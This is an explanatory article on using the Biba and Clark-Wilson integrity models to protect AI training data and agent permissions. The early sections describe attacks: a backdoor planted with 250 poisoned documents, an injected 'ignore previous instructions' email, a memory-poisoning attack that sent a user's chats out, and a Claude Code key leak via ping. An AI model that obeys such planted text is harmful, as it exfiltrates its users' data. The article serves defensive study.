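# Applying the Biba and Clark-Wilson integrity models to AI training data and agent permissions

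## Why poisoned data and injected instructions are integrity problems

The Biba and Clark-Wilson models are two sets of formal rules for protecting the integrity of a computer system, which means that nobody has changed its data or behaviour without the authority to do so. Kenneth Biba's model, published in 1977, ranks programs and data by how far people can trust them not to be corrupt, and limits how lower-ranked material may affect higher-ranked material. David Clark and David Wilson's model, published in 1987 with business records in mind, allows only certified programs to change important data.

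The Biba and Clark-Wilson models date from a time when programmers wrote out a computer's behaviour line by line. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind today's chatbots, gets its behaviour from text instead, and strangers wrote much of that text. Attackers exploit this by corrupting the text a model learns from (data poisoning) or the text it reads while it works (indirect prompt injection). Whether the two integrity models help against either attack depends on how developers build and run these AI systems.

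### Where training data comes from

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, using billions of numbers called weights that training adjusts a little at a time. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, describes the usual training stages with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, as its example. The developer first pretrains the model to predict raw internet text, which is plentiful but mostly poor in quality, and then fine-tunes it on a much smaller and better set of example answers. Next, people compare answers, and a separate reward model learns from those comparisons to score answers. Finally, reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards answers that score well.

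Developers also train models on text that other models wrote. This makes integrity harder to protect, because whatever influenced the model that wrote the text may also influence the model trained on it.

Outsiders can reach most of these stages. Pretraining text comes from the public web. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker can buy a listed domain and put new content there. Fine-tuning examples often come from outside contractors, and an attacker might get hired as one, though researchers have studied that route much less than the web.

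Data poisoning means placing data in a training set to change the trained model's behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), for example, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models on ordinary text plus 250 documents in which a trigger phrase came just before random gibberish. The trained models produced gibberish when a prompt contained the trigger phrase and wrote normally otherwise. Security researchers call this kind of hidden response a backdoor. Ordinary testing can easily miss a backdoor because a tester who does not know the trigger sees a normal model.

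### How an agent comes to act

An agent is a language model and software that acts on the model's output. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard design, called the agent loop, with the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager.

The software starts a conversation with a system message containing the developer's instructions, then adds the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, such as one that searches the mailbox and one that sends email. It turns all of this into a single string of text and feeds it to the model. The model outputs either an ordinary reply or a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that names a tool and its arguments. If the model calls the search tool, the software runs the search, adds the emails it found to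 the conversation and feeds the whole conversation to the model again. This repeats until the model outputs a reply for the user.

The model only proposes actions on the mailbox. Ordinary software then carries them out or rejects them. Nearly every control discussed later applies between the proposal and its execution.

Now suppose one of the emails contains instructions to ignore previous instructions and forward the top email in the mailbox to an outside address. The search tool fetches that email like any other and adds its text to the conversation, and the model may well output a tool call that follows the instructions. This is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content that an agent reads while working. It is called "indirect" because the attacker is a third party who never talks to the agent. The victim is often the agent's own user.

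### What the two attacks have in common

In both data poisoning and prompt injection, someone without authority over a trusted system writes text that changes how it behaves. The developer's own crawler collects the poisoned document, and the user's own agent fetches the email containing the injected instructions. The system's owner has permitted every access, so a control that only checks who may open which file misses both attacks.

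Vassilev and colleagues list both data poisoning and indirect prompt injection among the attacks that can cause an integrity violation, which they define as forcing a system to misperform against its intended objectives and produce output that suits the attacker. Both attacks can also serve other ends, such as making a system unusable. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) puts less emphasis on the injected text than on the system's inability to keep a stable order of who has authority to instruct it when it handles content from many sources with different levels of trust.

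Data poisoning and prompt injection differ in how long they last. Poisoned data alters the model's weights, so it reaches everyone who uses the model. An injection normally goes away when the conversation ends, but memory features can make it persist, much as poisoning persists in the weights. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, describes an attack on the ChatGPT app for macOS in which an untrusted document or website planted instructions in the app's store of remembered user preferences. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server. The attack let a stranger write to a store that the user had reason to treat as their own record.

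### Integrity is neither secrecy nor accuracy

Security textbooks divide the field into confidentiality, integrity and availability. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) apply this division to AI. Confidentiality means keeping weights, training data and conversations secret, integrity means nobody has tampered with the model, its training data or the systems around it, and availability means the service stays up. They argue that integrity gets the least attention of the three, because outages immediately cost companies money and there is already a body of work on weight theft.

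Secrecy concerns where information goes, while integrity concerns where influence comes from. People confuse them because one failure often leads to the other. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. An attacker hid instructions in a code file for the agent to read secret keys from a settings file and pass them to the network command `ping` as part of an address, which sent them to a server the attacker controlled. Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data out, but its developers had allowed `ping` to run without it. The attack began with an integrity failure, because the attacker used untrusted text to control the agent, though the resulting leak makes it look like a secrecy problem. An attacker with that much control could as easily have had the agent delete the files.

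Accuracy is harder to keep apart, because some writers fold it in. *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity* covers both poor training data and prompt injection under integrity, and it also asks that information be accurate. Among its examples of integrity failures is the Mars Climate Orbiter, lost in 1999 because one program calculated thrust in pound-seconds and another expected newton-seconds. That is a broader sense of the word than Biba's. Everybody involved in the Orbiter was authorised and nobody corrupted anything, so no rule about whose data may influence whose would have caught the error. (Clark and Wilson do include checks that data is in a valid state, which comes closer to accuracy but still falls short of truth.)

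So a stranger's web page can have low integrity even if everything on it is correct, and a trusted colleague's spreadsheet can have high integrity despite a typing error. Integrity rules also don't prevent the mistakes an agent makes with trusted data. Costa and colleagues note that a language model makes mistakes, such as misreading what the user wanted, even when all the data it reads is trusted, and that the consequences can resemble those of an attack.

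### Labels, provenance and the reference monitor

To apply any rule about influence, a system needs information about the data it handles. Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from and what people or programs did to it afterwards. A label is a short judgment based on that record, such as "trusted" or "untrusted", that travels with the data and that a program can act on. Somebody has to decide how to derive labels from provenance, and if the first label is wrong, every later decision that relies on it is unreliable.

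Information-flow control attaches labels to data and enforces rules on what labelled data may influence. If a program mixes trusted text with untrusted text, the result counts as untrusted. In the email example, the malicious message enters the conversation with an untrusted label, which then covers everything the model outputs from that conversation. If a rule forbids sending email to outside addresses from an untrusted conversation, the software refuses the call without having to recognise the attack. The drawback is that an innocent message from the same source triggers the same refusal. This problem is worse with a language model than with ordinary software, because the model mixes all its inputs and nobody can reliably tell which of them led to a given output.

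Something has to do the refusing. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, named it the reference monitor. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and Anderson's panel assumed that one of those people would be hostile and able to run programs on it. The reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

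- It must be tamper-proof.
- The system must invoke it on every access, without exception.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The last requirement exists because nobody can certify a mechanism without fully examining it. Anderson applied the test to a Honeywell machine of the day. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but the operating system switched that check off while doing work on the user's behalf, so the check did not always run. If the operating system itself is counted as the monitor, then the monitor had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse.

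A language model told to police its own tool calls does worse than the Honeywell, because the attacker's text goes straight into it and it has billions of weights that nobody knows how to check exhaustively. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats a user's program, and places the monitor outside it, where tool calls take effect. The comparable place in training is where a document enters the dataset.

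A reference monitor still needs a policy to enforce, and Anderson's three requirements do not supply one that fits AI. The Biba and Clark-Wilson models can supply that policy.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

These controls would be unnecessary if a model could keep instructions and data apart. Developers solved the same problem in databases, so it is reasonable to ask why they cannot do so in language models.

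SQL is the language in which programs query databases. Suppose a website builds its query by pasting in whatever name the visitor types. A visitor who types `tom' or '1'='1` produces this:

`SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'tom' or '1'='1'`

Since 1 always equals 1, the condition holds for every row and the database returns everybody's balance. The visitor has entered part of a command instead of a name. A prepared statement, or parameterised query, prevents this. The programmer writes the query with a question mark in place of the name, which fixes the query's structure, and passes the name separately. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* explains that the database then looks for a user whose name is the whole string `tom' or '1'='1`, and finds nobody.

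This works because SQL has a grammar. A parser can identify exactly which characters are command and which are value, and a value cannot later become a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) groups SQL injection with buffer overflows and cross-site scripting as older attacks in which systems treated data as commands. According to the paper, engineers brought these attacks under control by changing the structure of the system, after attempts to recognise malicious input had failed.

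English has no grammar that separates instructions from data. The same words, "Forward this to accounts", can be an order in one place and a quotation in another. Developers mark the parts of a conversation by role and put delimiters around untrusted documents, but these markers go into the same stream of tokens as everything else, and the model has only learned to give them weight. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such markers useful practice but denies that they form a hard security boundary. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, went further in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025, arguing that the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous because it leads engineers to expect a complete fix that may never arrive.

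*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible in a model that represents instructions and data in the same way and has no enforced separation between them. Such a model cannot reliably recover where a token came from, untrusted text enters the same computation that determines what the model does, and no finite amount of training can cover every rewording of an attack. The proof does not cover new architectures with separate channels for instructions and data, or software outside the model, which can still block a tool call.

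Even perfectly separating instructions from data would not fully solve the problem, because people often want an agent to follow instructions it finds. A name typed into a website is never meant to be a SQL command, but a user who asks an agent to complete the tasks on today's to-do list wants it to follow what the list says. Pretraining differs even more from the SQL case, since every document in the training set is there to change the model. Someone still has to decide whose text may have which effects.

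David C repeats a rule from a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Biba wrote nearly the same rule for operating systems in 1977. Applying this and related rules to AI means deciding which data may influence a model's training and which inputs may cause an agent to act.

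## Biba's integrity levels and what they guarantee

Biba's model came out of a US Air Force project to build the kind of shared computer that Anderson's panel had studied. According to Honeywell's *Project Guardian Prototype Secure Multics Specification* (1976), the project's goal was to design, develop and certify a secure version of Multics, a time-sharing operating system developed at MIT and Honeywell. The existing version was not secure. In *How the Air Force cracked Multics Security*, Van Vleck, who wrote the system's password code, describes later receiving a password on a slip of paper from the Air Force team that had broken in. The MITRE Corporation, a research contractor, worked on the theory and published Biba's part of it as *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977).

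The project already had a secrecy model, named after David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, that gives every program and file a secrecy level. A program may read only at or below its own level and write only at or above it, so information can move up in secrecy but never down. Landwehr (1981), in *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security*, points out that these rules limit who may change a file only according to how much harm its disclosure would do, which may have little to do with how much harm a bad change would do.

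Biba's example is a database of interstate transport routes. Many unimportant programs use it, so programs at every clearance need to read it. A few logistics programs depend on it in a national emergency, so hardly anyone should be able to alter it. To let every program read the database, its owner has to give it the lowest secrecy level, and the Bell-LaPadula rules then allow only the programs with the least clearance to write to it. Biba concluded that no single level could meet both needs and that integrity required separate levels.

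### Integrity as keeping to a code of behaviour

In the MITRE report, a program or group of programs has integrity if people can trust it to adhere to "a well-defined code of behavior". Biba does not judge the code itself, and compares such a program to a person of integrity, who keeps consistently to some standard, whether or not it is a good one. Someone outside the system must first establish that the program behaves properly. The model is meant to stop anyone from corrupting it afterwards.

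Biba sorts threats by whether they come from outside or inside the program and by whether they are direct or indirect. One program overwriting another's code is a direct attack from outside, while an indirect one uses a Trojan horse, a subroutine that looks useful but does harm when a trusted program runs it. Data poisoning and indirect prompt injection are also indirect attacks from outside, because the victim itself takes in the harmful material.

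Internal threats arise when a program is malicious or, more likely, incorrect. The report leaves these to program verification, proving that a program's code meets its specification. Access controls cannot stop these threats because the faulty program uses only files it is authorized to use.

### What a level measures

In Biba's model, subjects (*s*) are active things, such as running programs, and objects (*o*) are passive things, such as files. Each has an integrity level, written il(*s*) or il(*o*), and il(*o*) ≤ il(*s*) means the object's level is equal to or lower than the subject's. A level can also include compartments, such as logistics or budget control, and two levels with different compartments may be impossible to rank.

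An object's level depends on how much its sabotage could damage national security. A subject's level depends on how far people trust its user, and should be no higher than its job requires. Biba named the levels confidential, secret and top secret, after the secrecy levels. Landwehr calls this choice unfortunate, because information with top secret integrity may not be secret at all. The rest of this section therefore calls the levels low, medium and high. Biba thought that a person trusted not to leak information was unlikely to sabotage it. The University of Texas' *Policies and Channels II* gives the counterexample of a general who may have access to very confidential information and still be an unreliable source of intelligence.

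An integrity level is ambiguous because it can record either how important an object is or how good its contents are. Purdue University's *Integrity*, a lecture on Biba's report, distinguishes the two. If somebody corrupts the transport-route database, its quality falls but its importance stays the same. Ideally an object's quality is at least as high as its importance, and Biba's rules are meant to keep it there.

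### Rules for reading, writing and invoking

The model covers three kinds of access. A subject *observes* an object when it tests the object's information and can end up in a different state depending on the result. It *modifies* an object when it changes a value so that a later observation has a different result. It *invokes* another subject when it requests a service from that subject. Invocation is a special case of modification because the invoked subject changes state when it receives the request.

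In Biba's model, running code counts as observation because a program gets its instructions by reading the object that contains them. The same rule therefore applies to reading a file as data and to executing it. This makes Biba easier to apply to language models than most security rules, since nobody has to decide whether an email in an agent's conversation is data or instructions.

Execution is easy to confuse with invocation, and lecture notes such as UC Davis' *ECS 235A, Computer and Information Security* (2025) use "execute" for Biba's invocation rule. Strict integrity restricts execution and invocation in opposite directions, so a medium program may run code from a high file but may not invoke a high program.

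Biba proposed three policies that the reference monitor could enforce:

| Access | Low-water mark | Ring | Strict integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* observes *o* | Always allowed, but il(*s*) then becomes min(il(*s*), il(*o*)) | Always allowed, and il(*s*) stays the same | Only if il(*s*) ≤ il(*o*) |
| *s* modifies *o* | Only if il(*o*) ≤ il(*s*) | Only if il(*o*) ≤ il(*s*) | Only if il(*o*) ≤ il(*s*) |
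| *s*₁ invokes *s*₂ | Only if il(*s*₂) ≤ il(*s*₁) | Only if il(*s*₂) ≤ il(*s*₁) | Only if il(*s*₂) ≤ il(*s*₁) |

Here min means the lower of the two levels or, if they cannot be ranked, the highest level that lies below both. The policies differ only in the first row, which covers what should happen when a program reads something below its level. All of them stop a program from writing to anything above its level.

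Under the invocation rule, an ordinary subroutine call works only between subjects at the same integrity level. The call takes two invocations, one to make the request and one to return the answer, and a subject can invoke only subjects at or below its own level. A subject can therefore send a request to a less trusted one, but the less trusted subject cannot invoke the caller to return the answer.

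### The theorem

The modification rule forbids direct sabotage. Sabotage can also be indirect, as when a low-integrity file influences one program, which writes a second file that influences another program, and so on until something important changes. Biba calls such a chain an information transfer path. It consists of objects *o*₁, *o*₂, …, *o*ₙ₊₁ and subjects *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ, where each *s*ᵢ observes *o*ᵢ and then modifies *o*ᵢ₊₁.

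The theorem is that under strict integrity, if there is a path from *o*₁ to *o*ₙ₊₁, then il(*o*ₙ₊₁) ≤ il(*o*₁), so information only reaches objects at the same or a lower integrity level.

To prove it, take any subject *s*ᵢ on the path. It observed *o*ᵢ, so the first rule gives il(*s*ᵢ) ≤ il(*o*ᵢ). It modified *o*ᵢ₊₁, so the second rule gives il(*o*ᵢ₊₁) ≤ il(*s*ᵢ). Putting these together,

il(*o*ᵢ₊₁) ≤ il(*s*ᵢ) ≤ il(*o*ᵢ).

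So the integrity level cannot rise at any step, which means it cannot be higher at the end of the path than at the start.

The low-water mark policy gives the same guarantee, though the proof differs slightly. After *s*ᵢ reads *o*ᵢ, its level is at most il(*o*ᵢ), and nothing raises it again. Its later write to *o*ᵢ₊₁ therefore succeeds only if il(*o*ᵢ₊₁) ≤ il(*o*ᵢ). The proof assumes that each access finishes before the next begins and that the subject reads before it writes. If it writes first, the later read cannot have affected what it wrote.

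The ring policy has no such theorem, because a single program can carry information from a low integrity level to a high one. A high-integrity program may read a low-integrity file and then write to a high-integrity file.

Neither proof depends on the information's content or the attacker's skill, so the rules block useful information as strictly as they block attacks.

### One program under the three policies

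Suppose a medium-level program plans supply convoys. It works with four objects: the transport-route database (high), its own convoy schedule (medium), a file of drivers' reports that anyone can add to (low) and a public notice board (low). It tries five accesses in order.

| Step | Low-water mark | Ring | Strict integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the route database (high) | Allowed; planner stays medium | Allowed | Allowed |
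| 2. Read the drivers' reports (low) | Allowed; planner drops to low | Allowed | Refused |
| 3. Write the convoy schedule (medium) | Refused | Allowed | Allowed |
| 4. Write to the notice board (low) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| 5. Correct the route database (high) | Refused | Refused | Refused |

If an enemy plants a false report that a bridge is down, the ring policy lets the planner read it, and the planner may reroute every convoy. Biba admits that the ring policy offers no protection against this kind of indirect attack and makes the program responsible for checking whatever it reads. That may be reasonable to ask of a short program with a fixed input format. It is much less reasonable to ask of a language model, which needs the rules because it has difficulty resisting what it reads.

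The low-water mark keeps the false report out of the schedule, but the planner can no longer do its job. Biba wrote that a program can inadvertently "sabotage" its own processing by making the objects it needs inaccessible, and the only way to recover is to restart it. If the planner had written the schedule before reading the reports, the monitor would have allowed both steps. A programmer would therefore have to know the level of everything the program might read and order its steps accordingly, which Biba thought made general-purpose programming "awkward at best".

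Under strict integrity, the planner cannot read the drivers' reports, so it stays at medium. This makes recovery simple, but the planner gets no information about what the drivers have seen. If the bridge really is down, the schedule will still route trucks over it, even though the schedule is free of outside corruption. Biba acknowledged the general problem that strict integrity makes many objects unreadable to a given program.

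### Lowering the labels on files

The low-water mark could also apply to objects, so that a file's level drops when a less trusted program writes to it. Under this variant the monitor refuses none of the planner's five steps. The planner falls to low at step 2, and its writes lower the schedule at step 3 and the route database at step 5. The next program to read the database also falls to low, as does anything it then writes. Biba expected careless programs to bring every subject and object down to the lowest level in use, and rejected the variant because it reveals improper changes without preventing them. The route database's label would accurately reflect its quality, but the logistics programs would no longer have the good database they need.

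Biba did find a use for the same arithmetic as a record. In the audit policy, every subject and object has a *corruption level*, cl, which the system updates but never enforces:

- when *s* observes *o*, cl(*s*) becomes min(cl(*s*), cl(*o*));
- when *s* modifies *o*, cl(*o*) becomes min(cl(*s*), cl(*o*)).

An object's corruption level is thus the lowest level of any information that could have influenced it, whether or not it did. Even if the planner read the drivers' reports and ignored them, the schedule would still have a corruption level of low. Biba notes that tracing the data a program actually used would give a more precise value, but nobody can yet do this reliably for a language model.

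The MITRE report recommends the audit policy only where users are generally benign and enforcement would be impractical. The policy gives no protection, and an administrator learns of any corruption after it has happened.

### Why "the Biba model" usually means strict integrity

Biba recommended strict integrity for Multics. It protects against Trojan horses without the shifting levels of the low-water mark, and it is simple enough to understand and certify. Biba expected it to be most useful where many groups of programs need different degrees of protection and share a lot of data across levels. The ring policy was the fallback where strict integrity proved too cumbersome.

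This recommendation influenced which of the three policies became known as the Biba policy. Millen (2011), in the encyclopedia entry *Biba Model*, notes that the name came to mean strict integrity, and UC Davis also uses it that way. Work on AI agents draws on more than one of the three policies. *ClawMMU* (2026), a design for agent memory, gives derived memories the lowest authority of their inputs, which is the low-water mark. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) starts from the strict rule against reading down and runs into the convoy planner's problem, because an agent that treats its whole screen as untrusted keeps its integrity but becomes useless. So when a paper claims to apply Biba, it helps to check which reading rule it means.

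The complaint that strict integrity is hard to use is an old one. Landwehr cites David Bonyun, who thought it would be too constraining and proposed a slightly weaker rule. Biba had already conceded that the value of strict integrity would depend on its use in a real environment.

### The mirror image of secrecy, and where it breaks

Strict integrity is the Bell-LaPadula model turned upside down. Writing sl for the secrecy level, the two sets of rules are:

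| Access | Bell-LaPadula (secrecy) | Strict integrity |
|---|---|---|
| *s* observes *o* | sl(*o*) ≤ sl(*s*) | il(*s*) ≤ il(*o*) |
| *s* modifies *o* | sl(*s*) ≤ sl(*o*) | il(*o*) ≤ il(*s*) |

Biba's rules stop information from flowing to higher integrity levels, just as the secrecy rules stop it from flowing to lower secrecy levels. This similarity was convenient for the Air Force because MITRE's method for verifying the secrecy rules would work for integrity with little change. A system can enforce both sets of rules by giving every program and object a secrecy label and an integrity label and allowing only accesses that pass both tests. However, a program can then both read and write an object only if the program and object match exactly in both secrecy and integrity.

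The names and paths a program uses to find its data need as much protection as the data itself, because someone who renames a folder can send the program to the wrong file without touching the right one. Biba therefore required every folder in a file system to have an integrity level at least as high as that of anything inside it, all the way up to the root.

Biba's integrity rules mirror the secrecy rules exactly in their mathematics, but they require different assumptions. As Purdue University observes, a program cannot leak a secret it has never read, but it can introduce bad information without reading anything. The secrecy rules therefore hold even for an untrusted program, while the integrity rules require some trust in the program. Strict integrity and the low-water mark require trusting it not to produce bad data from good inputs, and the ring policy also requires trusting it to produce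 good data from bad inputs.

If that trust is misplaced, the theorem still holds but does not protect the data. A high-integrity program with a bug can fill the route database with errors while obeying every rule. Biba uses the monkey that eventually types *Hamlet* to illustrate that a suitably privileged program will sooner or later make an improper change by accident.

Irvine and Levin's *A Cautionary Note Regarding the Data Integrity Capacity of Certain Secure Systems* draws a related conclusion about systems that put ordinary commercial applications in front of a highly secure core. People can trust such a system with modifiable data only if the data's integrity is no higher than that of the applications they use to reach it. A user who edits a high-integrity record through a mediocre word processor has to rely on the word processor, however good the core is. Likewise, a person who has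 an AI agent edit records would have to rely on the agent.

The guarantee also depends on the initial labels, because strict integrity only preserves the levels people assign from outside the system. Biba could base users' levels on an existing system of clearances, but had no comparable procedure for deciding how trustworthy data was. Four years later, Landwehr found it unclear how the first systems to adopt strict integrity would assign levels to their objects.

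Biba's rules also provide no way to raise an integrity level. Even if ten officers inspected the bridge and confirmed that it was down, the drivers' report would still have a low integrity level. Someone with special authority would have to examine the report and relabel it, outside the rules that make the theorem true. Clark and Wilson objected to leaving such a common step outside the model. In their model, according to UC Davis's summary, a trusted person certifies the method for upgrading untrusted data instead of vouching for each piece of data.

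## Clark and Wilson's certified transactions

David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, published their model in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). Biba had worried about hostile programs on a military computer, while Clark and Wilson worried about employees who steal from a company through its accounts or damage the accounts by mistake. Such employees usually have permission to use the accounting system, so checking their identity does little good. Companies had faced this problem long before computers, and Clark and Wilson turned accountants' methods for handling it into rules for software.

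Six months later, 38 researchers, system designers and security managers met to test those rules. *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (Katzke and Ruthberg, 1989) reprints the original paper with criticisms from five working groups and a reply from Clark and Wilson.

### Two tools from bookkeeping

In a well-formed transaction, a user can change data only in set ways that keep it consistent. In double-entry bookkeeping, for example, every change to the books has two parts that must balance. To pay a supplier's $500 invoice, a bookkeeper takes $500 off the cash account and $500 off the record of what the company owes its suppliers. If someone writes a cheque and enters only the first part, anybody who adds up the books can see that they don't balance. Bookkeepers also wrote in ink and corrected mistakes with new entries, so the books also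 served as a log.

Books can balance and still be false, which is why companies also use separation of duty. Clark and Wilson divide a purchase into four steps:

1. authorise the order;
2. record the arrival of the goods;
3. record the arrival of the invoice;
4. authorise payment.

A different person does each step, and payment goes ahead only if the other three were done correctly. An employee who did all four could order goods from a company that does not exist, record a delivery that never happened, enter an invoice and approve the payment. The books would still balance, so only a count of the stockroom would reveal the fraud.

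Clark and Wilson call data internally consistent when its parts agree with each other, and externally consistent when it matches the world. A program can check internal consistency by arithmetic, but it usually cannot check external consistency because it cannot see, for example, what is in a stockroom. A company therefore relies on several people, who would all have to lie for a false record to be accepted.

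In a follow-up paper in Ruthberg and Polk's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Data Integrity* (1989), Clark and Wilson say the weakest form of separation of duty is to have two people each do the same task. They prefer to involve people with different motives, such as an accounts clerk who starts a funds transfer and a treasury supervisor who releases it.

### Data, procedures and checks

The model divides data into constrained and unconstrained data items. Only certified procedures may change a constrained data item, such as a ledger. An unconstrained data item, such as whatever a clerk types, comes from outside the system and has no guarantee of integrity.

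A transformation procedure is a program that takes constrained data from one valid state to another, for example by entering both halves of a payment. An integrity verification procedure checks that all the constrained data is in a valid state, for instance by balancing the books, and may include manual work such as counting stock. Under the model, each organisation defines "valid" for itself.

Certifying a procedure means examining it and vouching for it. The follow-up paper divides this into confirming that the program does what its specification requires and confirming that the specification matches the real process. A program that calculates depreciation exactly as specified is still wrong if the specification contains the wrong formula.

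### The nine rules

People must certify that:

- C1: every integrity verification procedure correctly checks that all constrained data is valid at the time it runs;
- C2: every transformation procedure takes valid constrained data to a valid state, for a stated list of data items;
- C3: the lists of who may run which procedure separate duties adequately;
- C4: every transformation procedure writes enough to an append-only log for someone to reconstruct what it did;
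- C5: every transformation procedure that takes in unconstrained data makes a valid change or no change, whatever that data contains.

The system must:

- E1: let only transformation procedures change constrained data, and only the items listed for them under C2;
- E2: let each user run only the procedures listed for that user, on the data listed with them;
- E3: authenticate every user who tries to run a transformation procedure;
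- E4: let only people with authority to certify a procedure change its lists, and stop those people from running it.

People have to do the certifying because whether a payment procedure is correct depends on the business. The enforcement rules can be the same for every application.

E2 links a user, a procedure and a set of data items in what Clark and Wilson call an access triple. A stockroom clerk might have permission to run the delivery procedure on the inventory and the order file, but not to open the inventory in a text editor or run the payment procedure. Ordinary file permissions cannot express this restriction because they record only that the clerk may write to the inventory.

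### Input from outside

C5 applies wherever untrusted data enters the trusted records, whatever the value of that data. A clerk recording a delivery might type 5, −5, "five", nothing or ten thousand random characters. The procedure has to turn each of these into a valid entry or reject it and leave the inventory unchanged.

The practical way to satisfy C5 is to define acceptable input and reject everything else. A programmer cannot satisfy it by blocking a list of known bad inputs, since nobody can be sure the list is complete. Defining acceptable input works for a delivery form because the definition is short and exact, such as a whole number between one and the quantity ordered. It is much harder when the input is free text, as it is for a training-data filter or an AI agent.

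The rule also doesn't guarantee that the input is true. If four boxes arrive and the clerk types 5, the procedure accepts a valid but false number. Separation of duty or a later stock count has to catch the error.

In Katzke and Ruthberg, the working group on assurance (the grounds for confidence that a system behaves as intended) argued that C2 already covers C5. This is strictly true, because a procedure fails C2 if any input can push it into an invalid state. But stating C5 separately makes it hard for a certifier to overlook unusual inputs.

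### Why certifiers may not run what they certify

E4 requires at least two people to put a new or altered procedure to use. Clark and Wilson consider this the most basic rule of separation of duty. Without it, a programmer could write a procedure that pays company money into their own account, certify it and run it.

The workshop's audit group wanted to delete E1, E4 and C3 because it thought E2 covered all three. It had a good case on E1, since E2 already limits every user to listed procedures. E4 is harder to delete because E2 depends on the lists but doesn't limit who may edit them.

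Separation of duty is meant to divide work between people, but a computer can distinguish only between accounts, so an employee with two accounts could certify a procedure from one and run it from the other. In Katzke and Ruthberg, Clark and Wilson apply separation of duty to this problem too, by requiring two people to register each new user. Passwords cause a similar problem, because an employee who gives one away lets a colleague act as two people. The follow-up paper therefore recommends sealed devices that answer a challenge from the system, because an employee can lend one only by handing it over.

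### The induction argument

The rules are meant to guarantee that valid data stays valid. Write V(*S*) to mean that the constrained data in state *S* is valid. The argument then runs as follows:

- An integrity verification procedure establishes V(*S*₀) for the starting state *S*₀.
- For every transformation procedure *T* and any outside input *u*, if V(*S*) holds, then V(*T*(*S*, *u*)) holds.
- Only transformation procedures change the data, so each new state *S*ₙ₊₁ is *T*(*S*ₙ, *u*) for some certified *T* and some *u*.

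So *S*₁ is valid because *S*₀ was, *S*₂ is valid because *S*₁ was, and so on for any number of transactions.

The logic is sound, but it needs several things to be true:

- The first check is correct (C1).
- Certifiers made no mistake about any procedure (C2) or any input (C5), and the computer runs the same program they examined.
- All certifiers use the same definition of "valid", and it covers all the constrained data together.
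- No other route to the data exists (E1), including through the operating system or a privileged member of staff.
- Procedures run one at a time, or with the same result as if they had. Halfway through a payment the cash account has changed and the debt has not. A second procedure that starts at that moment starts from an invalid state, and nobody certified it for that.

Even then, the induction covers only the data. If a thief empties the stockroom, no procedure runs and the inventory record becomes false anyway.

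In their reply to the workshop, Clark and Wilson point out that a company could avoid the first check by starting with an empty system, which has no data to be corrupt. They keep the integrity verification procedure anyway because they do not fully trust the rest of the method, just as companies with good daily controls still hold a yearly audit.

### Doubts about the induction

The assurance group strongly questioned whether anyone could carry out the induction on a real system. Its first objection was that "valid" was vague. Clark and Wilson's usual example of validity was that the books balance, but if that were the whole definition, staff could corrupt the accounts in any way that left them balanced.

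The group also suspected that the argument uses "valid" in two senses. A certifier checks one procedure and the few items it touches, but the conclusion is about all the data. The database group at the second workshop, in Ruthberg and Polk, gives the example of a payroll procedure and a medical-services procedure that both change an employee's sick-leave record. Each may be correct by its own department's rules and still interfere with the other. The group concluded that certifiers have to examine together all the procedures that share an item. A company that adds one procedure may therefore have to recertify several others.

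Integrity verification procedures may catch fewer mistakes than they seem to. The assurance group expected programmers to write each one as a mirror image of the specification for the procedure it checks. Most specification errors are omissions, so the check would probably omit whatever the procedure omits.

Some of the necessary checks take place outside the computer. Katzke and Ruthberg give the example of bank auditors who write to customers asking them to confirm their balances. Analyzing the bank's software cannot establish that the letters were sent or that anyone read the replies. Within the software, an uncertified display program can also show a manager the wrong figures even when the stored ones are right.

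The database group raised a more damaging problem. It expected any real application to include an uncertified override for changing constrained data directly, because designers cannot foresee everything. A single use of the override breaks the third step of the induction. The group found no database mechanism that would restore the guarantee afterwards, and its scenarios all relied on a person to report the change and repair any damage. The nine rules also make repair awkward, because certification under C2 covers a procedure only when its data is valid to begin with.

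The assurance group asked for a proof of a system, even a trivial one, checked by a theorem-proving program. But after looking at several existing and planned secure systems, it declared that enforcing the E rules was a solved problem.

### The case against Biba and Lipner

Clark and Wilson compare their model to a Biba system with two integrity levels, where unconstrained data is at the low level and constrained data is at the high one. Under Biba's rules, data typed by a clerk could enter the ledger only if a security officer or a specially trusted program raised its integrity level. Clark and Wilson thought it unrealistic to treat such upgrades as exceptions, because data entry is the most common use of a business system.

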